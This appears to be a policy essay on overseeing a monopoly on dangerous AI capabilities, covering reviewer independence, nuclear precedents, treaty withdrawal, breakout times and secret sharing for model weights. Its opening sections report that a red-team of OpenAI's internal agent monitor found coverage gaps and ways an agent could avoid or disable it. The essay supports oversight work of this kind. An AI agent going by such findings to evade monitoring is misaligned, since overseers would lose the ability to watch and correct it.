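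*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test of the program that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents for misalignment. The test was run by two researchers from outside safety organisations, one from METR and one from Redwood Research. They could read the company's code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They then gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report.

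Researchers estimated that between 75 and 94 percent of the work done by agents running on OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, according to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026). For Codex, OpenAI's internal coding agents, the figure was 99.2 percent. But a fault left about 10 percent of the eligible Codex work unmonitored from May to July. If both figures applied at the same time, the monitor covered at most about 89 percent of Codex work. It didn't cover reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began. The researchers also found several ways an agent could have avoided or disabled it.

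OpenAI redacted the details of one serious flaw from the published account, which seems reasonable because an attacker or a misaligned model could use them. OpenAI staff had already noticed the Codex fault, and they repaired it during the exercise. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also told the researchers that it had patched every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but METR had not checked this, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026). Reviewers of a monopoly would need a right to return and test the repairs.

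### Reviewers who depend on the company's consent

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, isn't independent, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but AI companies have given it access and tokens for its work.

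The criticism about authority is the hardest to answer. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit a new model to a leading British AI safety institute. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment, published as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR acknowledged that it had relied on good relations with the companies and that they had a "silent exit option", a way to drop out without public notice. The harsh verdict in October suggests that METR will criticise a company whose cooperation it needs, but it doesn't show what METR would do if it discovered something serious enough to end the relationship.

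A statute could make reviewers much less dependent on the sole holder by giving them a right of entry and a budget that the holder can't cut. Supplying them with expertise would be harder, because if only one body may work on AI for breaking into networks, most people who understand such models will be its current or former employees.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible along with their conclusions. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and outside scientists, who gain less from fast progress, could join the debate about standards. Readers could also recognise a lazy or overly friendly evaluator. A monopoly would have no competitors to copy its methods, but a bad reviewer could do more damage because there would be only one holder to review. Where evidence is too dangerous to publish,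 a second team with security clearance could repeat part of the work.

Cotra also thinks talk of "auditing" is premature while loss of control remains so hard to measure. Whether a monopoly holder's models are secretly misaligned is still a research question, but its compliance with a narrow mandate is easier to check. An ordinary auditor can find out whether the holder of a codebreaking monopoly sold translation software or refused a qualified customer.

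### An overseer that became a promoter

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, one of the most powerful committees in the history of Congress, had nearly all the oversight powers METR lacks. Congress created it in 1946, with nine members from each house, to oversee the new Atomic Energy Commission. The law required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee handled all legislation on atomic energy.

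The committee sometimes used this power to expose risks. In 1956 the commission approved construction of a reactor near Detroit although its own safety advisers weren't satisfied, and it tried to keep their report confidential. Members of the committee objected, and the next year Congress made such reports public.

But the committee also promoted the industry it oversaw. Its chairman Brien McMahon pressed President Truman to develop the hydrogen bomb, and later members pushed for more power reactors and for a law that limited the industry's liability for accidents. Critics pointed out that the members' own influence grew with the nuclear programme. The committee did much of its work in secret, and no other committee had the authority to offer a rival view. Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and divided its work among several others.

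An AI monopoly could easily produce the same kind of overseer. Legislators who spend years learning the holder's secrets may come to see its growth as their own achievement. A second committee with overlapping authority would help, as would limits on how long anyone may serve.

### A board that must approve each step

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a stronger reviewer for a project that the US government controls. The paper takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea. Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the power to decide whether the project may train a large model at a new level of compute, and whether it may use a new model internally for particular kinds of research.

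The project's engineers would have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, before training the base model, training the finished base model further, using the model internally, or giving it more permissions. Each step would need the approval of a supermajority of the board. On a board of five with a two-thirds rule, four members would have to agree, so two could stop the work. The project would wait if the evidence was inconclusive.

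Any member of the technical staff could act faster than the board by halting a training run immediately. The longer the pause lasted, the more senior the approval it would need. One team would check whether the project followed its safety rules, and a separate team would estimate the risk.

Hastings-Woodhouse compares this with existing nuclear bodies. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has up to five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, with no more than three from one party. The Department of Energy must respond to the board's recommendations but can reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes binding rules, which is closer to the paper's proposal.

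The proposed board would rule on technical safety and leave strategic uses of AI to others. That limit keeps the board from becoming too powerful, but it also means the board would have no safety reason to object if the holder of a hacking model used it against foreign banks and the model worked as intended. A limited monopoly would need another reviewer, probably a court, with power over how the holder uses its capability.

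### Why complaints need an exit

The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people unhappy with an organisation can leave it (*exit*) or complain (*voice*). Complaints carry more weight when the organisation knows the people complaining could leave.

Exit doesn't always help those who stay. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though customers could use lorries. The customers most able to demand improvements had left, and the railways could count on public money. A state-funded sole holder might likewise welcome losing its most troublesome member.

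The threat to leave therefore works only if the holder would lose something it needs. Forethought says that during negotiations over an international AGI project, America's partners could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them, stop their citizens from working on American AI, or build a rival "Airbus for AGI". The original Airbus began partly because European countries didn't want an American monopoly on airliners. A country that makes an essential machine has some leverage even if it could never build the AI itself.

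### North Korea leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article X of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw if the member itself decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have endangered its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. It gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, after the IAEA demanded to inspect two sites where it suspected hidden nuclear waste, and suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and North Korea expelled the inspectors.

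On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served 89 days of its notice ten years earlier. Many governments rejected this reasoning, but the treaty's members have never formally settled whether North Korea is still a member. The Security Council could not agree on any action over the withdrawal. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

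The three-month notice mattered much less than the reactor and plutonium plant North Korea kept while it was a member. A country without them could have left just as legally without getting any closer to a bomb. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed that states remain responsible for breaches they committed before leaving. The founders of an AI monopoly could go further and require a departing member to keep accepting inspections of any chips it bought under the arrangement.

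### How quickly a member could build its own

The conflict between the right to leave and the monopoly depends on *breakout time*, the time a departing member would need to build the forbidden capability. A short breakout time makes the right to leave valuable, but it also means that the monopoly could collapse soon after a member leaves.

Suppose a country joins a five-year monopoly on hacking AI and relies on it for software scans. Going without scans would cost the country $50 million a month, and developing its own model would cost $100 million. The sole holder overcharges from the start. The country should leave if five years of overcharging would cost it more than leaving. With a breakout time of one month, leaving costs $150 million, so the country should leave if the overcharge exceeds $2.5 million a month.

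Suppose also that the other members need six months to prepare for a new holder, and that each holder again has a 0.5 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe.

| Breakout time | Monthly overcharge that makes leaving worthwhile | Effect on the other members | Five-year risk if the country leaves at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $2.5 million | Unprepared for five months | 4.8 percent |
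| One year | $11.7 million | Ready six months early | 4.4 percent |
| Five years | $50 million | No new holder before the monopoly ends | 2.5 percent |

If breakout takes five years, the country would have to go without the service during that time if it left, so the holder can charge almost the full value of the service. If breakout takes a month, the country is well protected, but the monopoly is little more than a promise not to build. One departure might also frighten others into leaving. If ten members left at once, the five-year risk would be about 24 percent with a breakout time of one month and 20 percent with a breakout time of one year.

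A year looks like the best compromise in this example, since it limits overcharging and gives the others time to repair their systems. Keeping it at a year would be difficult. If computing power is the country's main constraint, and the amount needed falls tenfold each year, a project that takes a year now would take about five weeks a year from now, so inspectors would have to keep reducing the computing power that members may own. Open-weight models also limit how long breakout can take. As long as outsiders release models less than a year behind the frontier, any member can leave and download one.

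The same rules would also give members very different breakout times. The United States has so many chips and engineers that it might need only weeks, while a small country might never manage it alone. Even Britain, with a large nuclear industry, needed almost four years to prepare for leaving Euratom. The small members that have the most to fear from the holder would therefore get the least protection from the right to leave.

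### Leaving without building the capability

Founders could reduce the conflict by giving members leverage that doesn't depend on making their own hacking models. For example, they could share control over shutting the project down. Forethought proposes this for Intelsat for AGI, whose nine founders would all have shutdown switches. A badly treated founder could then threaten to stop the work rather than to copy it.

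But if any one founder could stop everything, accidents and blackmail would be likely. If each of the nine founders had a 2 percent chance each year of misusing its switch, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in five years would be about 60 percent (1 − 0.98⁴⁵). Forethought mentions a milder version, in which each founder owns part of the project's chips and can destroy only those. If the eight founders other than the United States shared half the chips equally, each could destroy about 6 percent, enough to register an objection but not to stop the project. All eight together could halve the project's computing power. Neither version would stop someone who had already copied the weights to another data centre.

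Founders could also divide control of the weights so that no member can leave with a working copy. Forethought suggests *Shamir's Secret Sharing*, a mathematical method for splitting a secret. The project would encrypt the weights and split the key into nine shares, any six of which, for example, would be enough to recover it. A computer would choose a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key, then give each founder one other point on its curve. Six points are enough to work out the curve and therefore the key, but five give no information about the key.

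A founder that left would take one share with it, which would be useless on its own. Unlocking the weights takes six of the nine shares, so the project could still unlock them if three founders left. Four unhappy founders could leave and block it from unlocking its stored weights, without any of them gaining the capability. This protects the weights only while they are locked. To run the model, the project has to decrypt them, and whoever operates the computers might keep a copy, so the founders would still need inspectors there.

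For most members, the right to leave would be most useful if they could switch to another supplier. A country that disliked one provider of software scans could then change to another within weeks, without needing its own engineers or chips. Forethought's draft treaty offers a weaker option. Countries outside the organisation can buy access to some of its models, but only if the organisation decides they are in good standing. A country that left after a dispute would therefore still depend on the organisation for access.

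A real alternative requires a second holder, so the monopoly becomes a duopoly. On the earlier numbers, that raises the five-year risk of catastrophe from 2.5 to 4.9 percent, still far below the 22 percent for ten holders. Reviewers could compare the two organisations. Whether customers gained would depend on how the two behaved. Hirschman warned that when every supplier is bad in the same way, unhappy customers may move from one to another, and no supplier loses enough of them to feel pressure to improve. Two holders that answered to allied governments might also refuse to serve the same countries. The second supplier would protect members best if it were in a different jurisdiction and had its own chips, so that one government's export order could not cut off both.
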